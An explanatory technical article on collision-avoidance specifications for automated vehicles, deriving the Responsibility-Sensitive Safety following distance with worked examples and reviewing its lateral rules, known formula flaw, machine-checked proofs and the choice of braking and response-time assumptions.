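# Safety margins and collision-avoidance specifications for autonomous vehicles

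## What a collision-avoidance specification says

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task within stated conditions. To judge whether it will crash, its developers and the authorities that approve it can count crashes. They can also use a collision-avoidance specification, which is a set of written rules for how the vehicle must move relative to everyone else on the road, precise enough for a computer to check. For example, the rules may state how far the vehicle must stay behind the car in front at a given speed and how hard it must brake once it gets too close. Engineers call the vehicle whose safety is at issue the ego vehicle.

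Showing that a self-driving car is safe by counting accidents alone takes a very large number of miles. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) put the human rate at about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. At an average of 30 miles per hour, a fleet would have to drive more than 30 million miles to support a claim that it is as safe as human drivers, and 30 billion to support a claim that it is a thousand times safer, which they thought the public would demand. The robotaxi company Waymo gave its total as more than 200 million driverless miles in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), which is well past 30 million but under one per cent of 30 billion. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also held that any change to the planning software restarts the count. That is strict, but miles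 driven before a change cannot rule out a flaw the change introduced.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a mathematical model of safe distances and of what a vehicle must do once a distance becomes unsafe. Three employees of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving technology, introduced it in a paper.

### Sense, plan, act

An automated driving system (ADS) works in three stages: sensing, planning and acting. Sensing builds a picture of the surroundings. Planning, which the industry also calls driving policy, chooses manoeuvres, such as lane changes, and the exact path. Acting turns those choices into commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the more detailed chain that engineers built for about two decades. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) collect raw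 data, and a localisation layer works out where the vehicle is on a map. Perception software detects and classifies objects and estimates their positions and speeds. Prediction software forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds, planning software picks a trajectory, and a controller follows it.

A distance rule suits this design because the perception software passes the planner a list of objects with positions and speeds, and a checking program can read the same list.

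Neural networks trained on driving data now usually handle perception and prediction, and increasingly planning. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes learned components that fuse sensor data into objects, predict what other road users will do and generate the vehicle's trajectory. Tesla went further in 2024. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software replaced the entire stack from camera to actuation, including thousands of lines of hand-written rules, with a single network. Acting needs learning the least. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set it aside because control theory already handles it well, and many learned planners still output a trajectory for a conventional controller to follow.

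Newer designs are usually called "end-to-end", a term that covers very different systems. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that many of them keep explicit intermediate products, such as maps of occupied space, and count as end-to-end because training tunes every part towards the final plan. The difference matters a lot for a specification, because a network that goes straight from pixels to a steering angle need not contain any variable for the gap to the car in front, so anyone who wants to check the gap must measure it some other way. Waymo keeps compact descriptions of objects and road layout inside its model partly for this reason. It also runs a separate onboard layer that checks each proposed trajectory. That layer uses AI too, but the limits it enforces come from physics and traffic law. NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software pairs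 an end-to-end stack with a parallel classical safety stack.

### Properties, assumptions and margins

The vocabulary for such rules comes from computer science, where a safety property is a statement that something bad never happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formalized this idea by treating a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. Every run that violates a safety property does so at some identifiable point, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair the violation. "The gap to the car in front is never zero" is a safety property because it is violated at the moment of contact. "The car eventually reaches its destination" is a liveness property, a statement that something good eventually happens. No finite recording can refute it, since the car might still arrive.

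This makes safety properties convenient to work with. A monitor can catch a violation as it occurs, and an engineer can prove compliance with an invariance argument, by showing that the condition holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves it. The drawback is that a car that never leaves its parking space also satisfies the gap property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In "drive to the airport without hitting anyone", reaching the airport is the liveness property and not hitting anyone is the safety property. A collision-avoidance specification states only the safety property. It does not require the car to be useful as transport, a goal that constantly conflicts with the safety margins.

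A safety specification consists of safety properties and the assumptions under which they must hold. Some assumptions concern the ego vehicle, such as the minimum deceleration its brakes can deliver. Others concern the road, and the most contentious concern other people. Many assumptions depend on the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which developers designed the system. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, includes among these conditions the environment, the geography, the time of day and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. Developers can assume more grip for a shuttle whose ODD excludes ice than for one that must run all winter.

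The safety margin is the amount by which a measured quantity exceeds the value the specification requires. Suppose the specification requires a gap of 30 m at the present speeds. A measured gap of 42 m leaves a margin of 12 m. A gap of 25 m leaves a margin of minus 5 m, which breaches the specification even though the vehicle has touched nothing. Developers write the rule about distance rather than contact because a breach of the distance rule comes early enough for the vehicle to respond.

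### Time to collision

Distance is not the only quantity one can put a margin on. Time to collision (TTC) is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and path. Hayward introduced it in 1972, as *Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes* (2022) recounts, and it remains one of the most widely used measures of its kind. When one car follows another,

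TTC = gap ÷ (speed of follower − speed of leader),

with the gap running from bumper to bumper. A 20 m gap that closes at 5 m/s gives a TTC of 4 s. For crossing paths the European Commission divides the ego vehicle's distance from the other party's line of movement by the ego vehicle's speed. A car 30 m short of a pedestrian's line at 15 m/s therefore has a TTC of 2 s, whether the pedestrian strolls or runs. In the general definition given in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), TTC is the earliest future time at which the predicted distance between the two is zero, or infinity if the predicted paths never meet. The same review finds the measure much less valid at intersections, under most ways of predicting motion, than in car following.

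TTC takes little computation and is easy to explain, and regulators have based thresholds on it. But it can be badly misleading. If two cars are travelling 2 m apart on a motorway, both at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the closing speed is zero and the TTC is infinite. If the leader then brakes at 6 m/s² while the follower holds its speed, the cars collide in about 0.8 s, before many drivers would have touched the brake pedal. TTC also doesn't reflect how fast the pair is travelling. The 4 s in the earlier example could describe a car at 10 m/s behind one at 5 m/s, or a car at 35 m/s behind one at 30 m/s, but the faster follower needs far more road to stop.

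Both defects come from assuming that present speeds stay constant. A better specification has to cover what the leader might do next, so it needs an assumption about how hard other drivers brake.

### Why "never be in a collision" cannot be the rule

A specification cannot assume nothing about other road users and still require that the ego vehicle never collide with anyone, because no vehicle could meet that requirement. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues illustrate this with a car in the middle of a multi-lane road, surrounded by vehicles ahead, behind and on both sides. If one of them swerves into the car, it has nowhere to go. They call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any future time, and no action open to the surrounded car is absolutely safe. A designer cannot forbid the situation either, because it occurs on every highway with more than two lanes, and a car that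 had to avoid it would have to stay parked.

Human drivers face the same problem. Tort law, which deals with civil wrongs, imposes a duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A driver who allowed for the worst that everyone nearby might do could not drive at all, so drivers make reasonable assumptions about the worst they need to expect. RSS expresses one interpretation of this duty mathematically. Its goal is for the vehicle never to cause an accident and to be cautious enough to make up for reasonable mistakes by others.

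Specifications therefore take a conditional form:

*If other road users behave within these limits, the ego vehicle does not cause a collision.*

The RSS specification for a single-lane road assumes that the car in front never reverses and never brakes harder than a stated limit. Under these assumptions, a follower that keeps the required distance, and brakes as prescribed whenever the distance becomes too short, never hits the car in front. The required distance depends on both cars' speeds, the follower's response time and the assumed acceleration and braking rates.

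The guarantee holds only if the car in front brakes no harder than the assumed limit. If it brakes harder, the ego vehicle can comply with every rule and still crash. A developer could also make the property easy to satisfy by assuming that everyone else brakes gently. But with no limit on the leader's braking, the ego vehicle must treat every car in front as if it were standing still, and traffic stops flowing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that regulators should set these values, because choosing them means deciding what drivers may expect of one another.

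A specification also has to define "cause" carefully. The rule that whoever hits the car in front is to blame doesn't work when two cars are creeping up a hill and the one in front rolls back into the one behind. By common sense the front car is to blame, and the formal definition has to give the same result.

IEEE Standard 2846, published in April 2022, lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that a developer's safety model must take into account in a set of common driving scenarios. For car following, it lists the assumption that the leader's braking has an upper bound. The list covers behaviour that is reasonably foreseeable, which IEEE (2022) defines as technically possible and with "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The standard leaves open how a vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) should alter the assumptions, according to *An Ontology-based Approach Towards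 Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024). *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) observes that the standard prescribes no behaviour for the ego vehicle and does not guarantee that conforming vehicles are safe with one another. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) does offer such a guarantee, with a proof that no collisions occur if all road users keep to the assumptions and respond as prescribed.

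### Faults, misperception and bad decisions

An ADS can hit the car in front for quite different reasons, and engineers deal with them under different standards.

| Source of danger | Example, when the car ahead brakes | Standard | Does a distance property address it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty hardware or software | The brake controller fails and the ego vehicle does not slow | ISO 26262 | No. It presupposes working brakes |
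| A working system that misperceives or is otherwise inadequate | Low sun dazzles the camera, and the software puts the car ahead too far away | ISO 21448 | No. The check uses the wrong distance |
| A bad driving decision | The measured gap is correct and too short, and the planner holds its speed | ISO 21448 in part; IEEE 2846 for the assumptions | Yes |

ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for functional safety, meaning safety from malfunctions. ISO 21448, released in June 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), meaning safety from hazards that arise even though every component works as built. The European Commission similarly distinguishes functional safety from what it calls operational safety, which covers problems such as missed detections, fog and foreseeable misuse. The aim in both cases is the absence of unreasonable risk, which the Commission defines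 as risk above that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable service. This criterion applies to overall risk, whereas a distance property is either met or violated at each instant.

In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues called the safety of driving decisions "nominal safety" and complained, fairly at the time, that no standard covered it. They added that the most functionally safe vehicle in the world could still crash into everyone through bad logic. ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, now covers some of these decisions. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a truck with plates of ice on top drives ahead of the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle's sensors can observe the truck's load only to a limited extent, so it does not drop back. When the ice falls, the evasive manoeuvre its designers specified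 sends it towards a car in the next lane. The sensing limit and the badly designed manoeuvre both count as SOTIF problems, but distinguishing them is useful because they need different remedies. A better rule for evasive manoeuvres does not help the sensors detect the ice.

A distance property applies to the planner's decision, not its internal workings. A checker can compare a proposed trajectory with the required gap whether hand-written code or a neural network produced it, which is much of the property's appeal now that networks do the planning. However, the check depends on perception. The IEEE working group behind Standard 2846 puts perception and prediction errors outside the standard's scope. At Waymo, the learned model that generates the trajectories also produces signals for validating them, so at least some of the checking layer's inputs come from the same model as the plans it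 checks. If the rule requires 30 m, the true gap is 20 m and the perception software reports 35 m, the check passes even though the vehicle is 10 m too close.

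## How a safe distance is derived

RSS starts from five rules that a driving instructor might give:

1. Do not run into the car ahead.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on your right of way if someone else fails to yield.
4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave each rule a mathematical form. In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo (2022) describes each formal rule as pairing a condition on present positions and speeds with a manoeuvre that avoids a collision whenever it begins while the condition holds. The vehicle therefore has to check that braking now would still avoid a collision, but it doesn't need an accurate forecast of the next ten seconds of traffic.

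### The following distance, term by term

For two cars that never reverse on a single-lane road, the gap between them has to cover the worst sequence of events within stated limits. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as the limits allow. The rear car accelerates throughout its response time, then brakes only as hard as the rule requires. If it still stops short of the front car, the original gap was safe.

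The safe distance depends on six quantities. The rear and front cars travel at speeds v_r and v_f, and the rear car's response time is ρ (rho). The rear car accelerates at no more than a_accel while it responds, then brakes at a rate of at least a_min,brake. The front car brakes at a rate of no more than a_max,brake.

A car at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a stops after v²/(2a). While responding, the rear car covers v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + ρ a_accel, from which it must then stop. The front car also moves forward while it brakes, and the rear car can use that stretch of road, so its length comes off the total:

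d_min = max(0, v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_accel)² / (2 a_min,brake) − v_f² / (2 a_max,brake))

The formula needs the "max" because the sum is negative when the front car is much faster than the rear car, and a negative gap is meaningless.

Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h). The rear car has a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of 2 m/s² and guaranteed braking of 5 m/s², and the front car has maximum braking of 8 m/s².

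| Term | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| v_r ρ | Travel during the response time at the initial speed | 12.5 m |
| ½ a_accel ρ² | Extra travel from accelerating meanwhile | 0.25 m |
| (v_r + ρ a_accel)² / (2 a_min,brake) | The rear car's braking distance from 26 m/s | 67.6 m |
| − v_f² / (2 a_max,brake) | The front car's braking distance, subtracted | −39.1 m |
| d_min | Required gap | 41.3 m |

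The rear car's acceleration adds only 0.25 m of travel directly, but it also raises the car's speed to 26 m/s, which lengthens the braking distance by 5.1 m.

Mobileye compares the formula with the two-second rule that human drivers learn, which would give 50 m here. The formula's distance grows faster with speed than the rule's, because its braking terms grow with the square of speed. With the same parameters and both cars at equal speed, the formula requires 11.1 m at 10 m/s, compared with 20 m under the rule. At 35 m/s, it requires 70.8 m, compared with 70 m. The formula's results depend heavily on the chosen braking rates and response time, and choosing them is a separate problem.

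The formula compares where the two cars come to rest. That is enough only if they cannot collide before both have stopped, so the derivation needs two more steps.

The first step reduces all permitted behaviour to the worst case, in which the front car brakes at the limit while the rear car accelerates for the whole response time and then brakes at the minimum rate. At every instant, the front car is then as far back, and the rear car as far forward, as permitted behaviour allows. If the cars don't touch in this case, they don't touch in any other.

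The second step finds the moment when the gap is smallest. While the front car is moving, it loses speed faster than the rear car does. If the front car starts out faster, the gap grows until the two speeds are equal, then shrinks until both cars have stopped. If the rear car starts out faster, the gap shrinks the whole time. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when the rear car stops, so it is enough to check those two moments. Hasuo works through the same argument using four possible patterns of the two speed curves.

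### Dangerous situations and the proper response

When the gap is smaller than d_min, RSS classes the situation as dangerous and requires both cars to follow a set of limits called the proper response. For the first ρ seconds, the rear car may do anything except accelerate harder than a_accel. After that, it must brake at a_min,brake or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops while the situation is still dangerous, it must stay stopped. The front car must not brake harder than a_max,brake.

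"Dangerous" is a technical term here, and it covers many situations that end without a crash. Suppose the gap in the example is exactly 41.3 m when the front car starts to brake at 8 m/s². Half a second later, the front car has slowed to 21 m/s, the rear car has reached 26 m/s and the gap is 40.0 m. The formula requires 58.6 m at these new speeds, so the safety margin is about minus 18.5 m. The rear car then brakes at 5 m/s². The front car stops 3.1 s after it started braking, and the rear car stops at 5.7 s, just as the gap reaches zero. The cars avoid a crash despite the large negative margin because the required distance already included room for the response.

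### Why a car that responds properly never hits the car in front

The formula covers a single braking episode, but a real drive can have any number of them as the gap opens and closes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore extended the result by induction. They divided the drive at a sequence of times and showed that the situation is not dangerous at any of these times and that no collision happens between one and the next.

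The sequence begins at t₁, when the rear car first sets off. The proper response forbids the car from starting in a dangerous situation, so t₁ is not dangerous. The car also cannot have hit anything ahead of it, because it has not yet moved.

Now suppose the situation is not dangerous at some later time in the sequence. If it never becomes dangerous afterwards, there is no collision, because the gap would have to fall below d_min before it could reach zero. If it does become dangerous, the gap at that moment has only just reached d_min, which is by definition enough for the rear car to respond late, brake at the minimum rate and still stop in time. So no collision occurs during the response, which ends when the gap becomes safe again or the rear car stops. If the gap becomes safe, that moment is the next time in the sequence. If the rear car stops, it waits until the situation is no longer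 dangerous, and the next time in the sequence is when it sets off again. The same reasoning applies from that time.

The rear car can safely get a new response time whenever a new dangerous episode begins, because the gap at the start of each episode is large enough to cover the full delay.

The argument depends on the gap shrinking continuously through d_min. The gap can only shrink this way on a single-lane road, but on a motorway a car from the next lane can cut in 10 m ahead. The gap then drops from 60 m to 10 m at once, without ever equalling d_min. The formula for following distance does not protect against this, so RSS needs a separate rule for sideways movement.

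### One pair of cars at a time

Under RSS, the ego vehicle considers each neighbour in traffic separately, because the computation would grow very rapidly if it had to consider every combination of what they might do together. Each pair yields an upper limit on the ego vehicle's acceleration, and the ego vehicle obeys the lowest. If the car ahead requires it to brake at 5 m/s² or harder and a car merging from the right requires only that it not speed up, braking at 5 m/s² satisfies both. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this a star-shaped calculation, with the ego vehicle at the centre.

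RSS works only because its duties are chosen so that a car can meet them all at once. If the front car also had a duty to speed up a little when someone approached fast from behind, a car with a tailgater behind it and a braking car ahead would have to accelerate and brake at the same time. RSS therefore gives the front car no duty to make room. Its lateral rules follow the same principle. A car with neighbours too close on both sides has to stop moving sideways, since it could not move away from both.

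The pairwise structure also supports the proof. If no two cars collide and no two duties conflict, the whole road is free of collisions, however many cars are on it.

### The premise about brakes

The second step of the derivation relied on the front car losing speed faster than the rear car. This holds if the rear car's guaranteed braking, a_min,brake, is weaker than the front car's assumed maximum, a_max,brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention this condition only in passing in their proof, but Hasuo calls it crucial.

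The formula can fail when the rear car brakes harder than the front car. In one example with no response delay, the rear car travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the front car travels at 15 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². The rear car stops in 25 m and the front car in 28.1 m, so the formula gives a required gap of zero. But the rear car is faster for the first 1.25 s, during which it covers 18.75 m and the front car covers 15.6 m, so the gap shrinks by 3.1 m. If the cars start 2 m apart, they collide after half a second, with the rear car still 3 m/s faster. The formula misses this collision because it uses only the stopping distances, which would put the rear car 5 m behind the front car once both had stopped.

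Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, identified this problem while checking RSS in a joint project with Intel, Mobileye's owner. Their correction applies when the rear car has the better brakes and is still the faster car at the end of its response time. It adds the distance by which the gap shrinks during the response time to the distance by which it shrinks from then until the speeds match. The required gap is the larger of this sum and the original d_min. With no response delay the sum reduces to

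(v_r − v_f)² / (2 (a_r − a_f)),

where a_r and a_f are the two braking rates. In the example this is 25 / 8, or 3.1 m. The same term appears in the distance formula that Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ScenePilot*, use to separate avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones when they generate simulated test scenarios.

How much this matters in practice depends on what a_min,brake means, and the literature defines it inconsistently. Hasuo defines it as the hardest comfortable braking, which will nearly always be gentler than another driver's emergency stop. Koopman and colleagues define it as the least the rear car's brakes can deliver. Under their definition, a well-equipped robotaxi behind a loaded lorry could easily break the premise if its developer set a_max,brake to suit the lorry. Using one high value of a_max,brake for every vehicle ahead avoids the problem but requires longer gaps.

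The flaw is in the formula, not the underlying definition. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defined a distance as safe if the prescribed behaviour leads to no collision at any point, which excludes the 2 m gap. Mobileye's later paper *Vision Zero* (2019) keeps this definition but drops the fixed braking rates. It describes each car by a braking profile, a curve of its speed from now until it stops, and counts a distance as safe if both cars can follow their profiles to a standstill without touching.

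### Oncoming traffic

When two cars approach each other in the same lane, both have to brake, so their stopping distances add up instead of partly cancelling as they do when one car follows the other. The required gap is the total distance both cars cover during the response time, possibly while accelerating, plus their full braking distances.

When two cars approach each other head-on, RSS requires the one travelling against the lane's direction to brake harder than the other. Suppose each drives at 15 m/s, with the same response time and acceleration as before, and the wrong-way car must brake at 5 m/s² and the other at 4 m/s². Each covers 7.75 m while responding, and they then need 25.6 m and 32 m to stop, so the required gap is 73.1 m. One car following another at the same speed would need 19.3 m under the earlier parameters.

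This definition also covers a driver who reverses quickly into a parking space and hits the car behind. The two cars were moving towards each other, so both had a duty to slow down, and the rear car is no longer automatically at fault under the formal model.

### Lateral distance and cutting in

RSS treats sideways movement separately, partly because no car holds a perfectly straight line. It ignores small wobbles within a tolerance μ (mu). The lateral distance between two cars is safe if both could accelerate towards each other for the response time, then brake sideways until neither is drifting, and still end up at least μ apart. With illustrative values of 0.2 m/s² for lateral acceleration and 0.8 m/s² for lateral braking, and a response time of 0.5 s, two cars that hold their lanes need about 6 cm plus μ between them. If one is drifting towards the other at 0.5 m/s, they need about 53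 cm plus μ.

Real lanes bend and change width, so RSS first maps each lane onto a straight strip of constant width. It measures lateral position as a fraction of the lane's width. A car that follows the edge of a widening lane therefore has no lateral speed, although it is moving away from the centre line.

Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways at the same time. Cars side by side on a motorway are too close lengthwise, and cars in a queue are too close sideways, but neither arrangement is a problem in itself. RSS therefore counts a situation as dangerous only when both distances are unsafe. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) still applies this test.

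The required response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If the cars were side by side and one drifted over, the lateral distance failed last, so the drifting car must stop moving sideways. A neighbour holding its lane already complies. If the cars were in line and the gap closed, the rear car must brake. Under RSS, a driver who moves over is at fault only if the lengthwise gap is already unsafe, which makes "do not cut in recklessly" a checkable rule.

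### Right of way

The lateral rule is unworkable at junctions. A car approaching on a side road is moving sideways at high speed relative to the main road, so every car on the main road would have to brake for every car that approached a stop sign.

RSS therefore assigns priority to routes. Two cars on crossing routes are at a safe distance if the one without priority can still respond, brake and stop before it enters the other's route. With the parameters of the first example, a car at 10 m/s on the side road must be at least 17.35 m from the main road. As long as it is, traffic on the main road may carry on normally. If the distance then becomes unsafe, the car without priority must brake.

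Two cars also count as safe if one is far enough ahead of the other to satisfy the ordinary following rule, as when a car merges into a gap. They also count as safe if they will pass the crossing point at different times, whatever they do within their limits.

A green light gives a route priority, which affects what a driver may expect of others but never entitles anyone to hit a car that is already in the way. If a car is stuck in the middle of a junction, a driver with a green light and enough distance to stop must stop.

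The same scheme applies to pedestrians, with different parameters. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a standing pedestrian a response time of 0.5 s and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², so vehicles must be able to stop at least 50 cm from the person. For a pedestrian running at 10 km/h they state a distance of roughly 15 m, although the same parameters give about 5 m. Someone waiting on the pavement at a red pedestrian light has no priority, so a car may pass at normal speed. If the person steps out, the car must stop if it still can, and if it can't, it is not responsible under RSS.

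A car park has no lanes to measure against, so RSS works with sets of possible paths. The car's response is to brake while roughly keeping to its current curve. As before, this response does not depend on where the other car is, so having several cars nearby cannot create conflicting duties.

### Limited visibility

A car cannot respond to something it cannot see. The most cautious policy would be to assume that every hidden spot contains a vehicle moving at the worst possible speed. Under that policy, a driver could never pull out past a building, because a car might be coming at 200 km/h.

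RSS permits two assumptions about hidden road users that make driving possible. The first is that they keep within a speed limit, which can depend on the place and on who has priority. For instance, a driver may assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car will not suddenly jump out. The second is that hidden road users have been responding properly.

Motorway driving depends on this second assumption. At 30 m/s, a car needs 45 m to stop, even with braking of 10 m/s². If the follower had to allow for a stationary car hidden in front of the leader, it would have to keep a gap of at least 45 m, and motorway traffic often keeps much less. The follower may therefore assume that the leader is keeping its own safe distance from whatever is ahead of it. If the leader isn't, and swerves around a stationary car at the last moment, the follower may hit that car without having broken any rule.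 The stationary car did nothing wrong either, and the leader took no part in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that nobody is clearly responsible for such a crash.

They do prove that it cannot happen if everyone complies, because anything that hides two cars from each other lies between them and must respond properly to both. In the motorway case, the leader would have braked in time for the stationary car, and the follower would have braked for the leader.

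### The duty to evade

The preceding rules determine who must respond to a danger. The fifth rule applies when the other party should respond but doesn't. If a neighbour keeps drifting into the ego vehicle's lane, the ego vehicle may not hold its course and allow a collision just because the neighbour would be at fault.

To decide whether it can escape, the ego vehicle uses a simple forecast in which the other car keeps its present acceleration, or keeps slowing until it stops. It then searches for a manoeuvre that avoids a collision under this forecast and ends in a situation that is no longer dangerous. The manoeuvre must respect acceleration limits and begin in a way that is consistent with the proper response to every other road user. If such a manoeuvre exists, the ego vehicle must carry it out. In Mobileye's example, if an object suddenly appears in the vehicle's path, the vehicle should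 swerve into the next lane, even across a line it may not normally cross, provided that this causes no other crash.

This rule offers much less certainty than the following distance, because the escape depends on the other car behaving as forecast. A driver who is already behaving badly may well not do so.

### What the machine-checked proofs established

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, where gaps are easy to miss. Several groups have since redone them in proof assistants, programs that accept a proof only if every step follows from stated definitions and axioms. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to keep a safe distance but does not specify how large it must be. Before RSS, Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff had defined this distance precisely and proved their definition correct in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance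 Traffic Rules*.

Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff used the proof assistant Isabelle to check RSS in *Modeling and Analysing Cyber-Physical Systems in HOL-CSP*. They modelled each car as a process that observes everyone's position and speed at intervals and picks an acceleration that RSS allows. They concluded that the theorem was true but the published proof was invalid. As they read it, the proof relies on the inference that two braking cars never touch during an interval if the front car is ahead at the beginning and at the end. The cars at 20 and 15 m/s show why this doesn't follow. The criticism seems too strong for the following-distance formula as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state it, because the gap is smallest at one end of the interval under their premise about brakes. But they never wrote out the step from the extreme case to all permitted behaviour.

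Crisafulli and colleagues also objected that the original proof did not distinguish the response time from the interval at which the car's computer takes readings. The response time is a property of the car that engineers have to justify, whereas the proof should hold for any sufficiently short sampling interval, as their own proof does.

Their proof needed a stronger property than "the cars have not collided". Two cars 1 m apart with a closing speed of 20 m/s have not collided yet, but nothing can keep them apart. The property they used is that the gap always exceeds the difference between the two braking distances:

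gap > v_r² / (2 a_min,brake) − v_f² / (2 a_max,brake)

This is the RSS distance with the response time set to zero. For the two cars at 25 m/s in the earlier example, it is 23.4 m. Between 23.4 m and 41.3 m, the rear car has to brake and still has room to stop. Below 23.4 m, the rear car hits the front car if both brake at their assumed rates. Proving that every permitted step preserves the property took about 700 lines. Extending the result from two cars to any number took only about 100 more, which supports the original claim that the extension was easy.

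Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, proved essentially the same property with a different tool, KeYmaera X, which handles systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. Two independent proofs in different logics make an error in the basic theorem very unlikely. Their proof covers every controller that stays within the RSS limits, so it would also cover a neural network whose decisions stay within them. They also proved the version for oncoming traffic and compiled a verified controller into Python, though the compilation step treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact.

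They also proved that the formula cannot be improved without more information, because if the initial gap is shorter than d_min by any amount, some permitted behaviour leads to a crash. Crisafulli and colleagues proved that a shorter distance is safe when the rear car's chosen acceleration is known. The original formula allows for a rear car that accelerates as hard as it can throughout the response time. A car's computer sets the acceleration, so it can put the actual value into the formula instead. With zero acceleration, the 41.3 m in the example falls to 35.9 m. In Crisafulli and colleagues' figures for 130 km/h, the distance falls by 25 m with a response time of 1 s, but by only 1 m with 0.03 s.

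The lateral rules turned out to be much harder. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues omitted the proof of their lateral formula, calling it straightforward. Crisafulli and colleagues needed 64 separate cases for a lateral version, mainly because a car can drift left and then right without pausing, whereas a car moving forward must stop before it reverses. Strauss and Mitsch left the lateral case to future work for the same reason.

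Machine checking also forces authors to state their assumptions. Strauss and Mitsch had to write down that the cars start at a safe distance and that a_min,brake is smaller than a_max,brake. Crisafulli and colleagues list five assumptions:

- Every car knows the exact position, speed and acceleration of every other car.
- A car's motion depends only on the acceleration it has chosen, which stays constant between readings.
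- No car mistakes one kind of road user for another.
- All road users follow the same strategy.
- All cars stay in their lanes.

Perfect sensing is the least realistic of these assumptions, but the one about motion can also fail. Koopman and colleagues point out that gravity works against the brakes on a downhill slope, and that a car in a tight bend uses grip for cornering that it would need for stopping. A car that begins to brake on a straight, level road and finishes on a downhill bend may not achieve the braking rate assumed in the proof.

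Later work has extended the proofs to more complicated settings. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) presents the first formal framework for proving that a control strategy is safe at an intersection. Any such proof assumes that every vehicle follows the rules, which the paper acknowledges may not be true. Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024), in *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*, verified a design that includes a black-box AI controller. They started with a simple abstract model and added detail in stages, with a proof at each stage.

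## Choosing the assumptions about other road users

The RSS proofs hold for any parameter values, so they do not help a developer choose those values. At 25 m/s, the same rule can require a gap of 30 m or 80 m, depending on what the developer assumes about the car's brakes, its response time and the driver ahead. The guarantee applies on a real road only if those assumptions are true there.

### One parameter at a time

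In the earlier example, two cars at 25 m/s needed a gap of 41.3 m. The table below changes one value at a time. The last column shows how many cars per hour one lane could carry if every car were 5 m long and kept exactly the required gap.

| Change to the example | Required gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None (response time 0.5 s, own braking 5 m/s², front-car braking 8 m/s²) | 41.3 m | 1,940 |
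| Response time of 1 s | 59.8 m | 1,390 |
| Front-car braking of 10 m/s² | 49.1 m | 1,660 |
| Unlimited front-car braking | 80.4 m | 1,050 |
| Own braking of 4 m/s² | 58.2 m | 1,420 |
| Own braking of 6 m/s² | 30.0 m | 2,570 |

Doubling the response time adds 18.6 m. The car covers 12.5 m of that at its initial speed in the extra half-second, and the rest comes from the longer time it may spend accelerating.

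Assuming that the front car can brake harder increases the required gap by at most 39.1 m, which is the stopping distance the formula subtracts for that car. If the front car could stop instantly, the gap would be 80.4 m.

Reducing the ego vehicle's own braking by 1 m/s² adds 16.9 m to the required following distance, over twice as much as assuming the front car can brake 2 m/s² harder. A developer can at least measure the ego vehicle's braking on a test track, although Koopman and colleagues list many things that lower it later, including worn or overheated brakes, shallow tyre tread and water splashed onto the brakes from a puddle.

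A false assumption doesn't always lead to a crash. Suppose the ego vehicle keeps its 41.3 m gap and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8 m/s². If the ego vehicle accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes at only 5 m/s², it hits the stationary car at about 32 km/h. If it accelerates the same way but then brakes at 8 m/s², it stops with more than 17 m to spare. The formula combines several worst cases that rarely happen together, so most drives leave some spare distance.

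### Soundness against usefulness

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe choosing the values as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. A model is sound to the extent that real traffic stays within its assumptions, and useful to the extent that a car following it can drive normally. Assuming that the front car can brake harder makes the model more sound but less useful.

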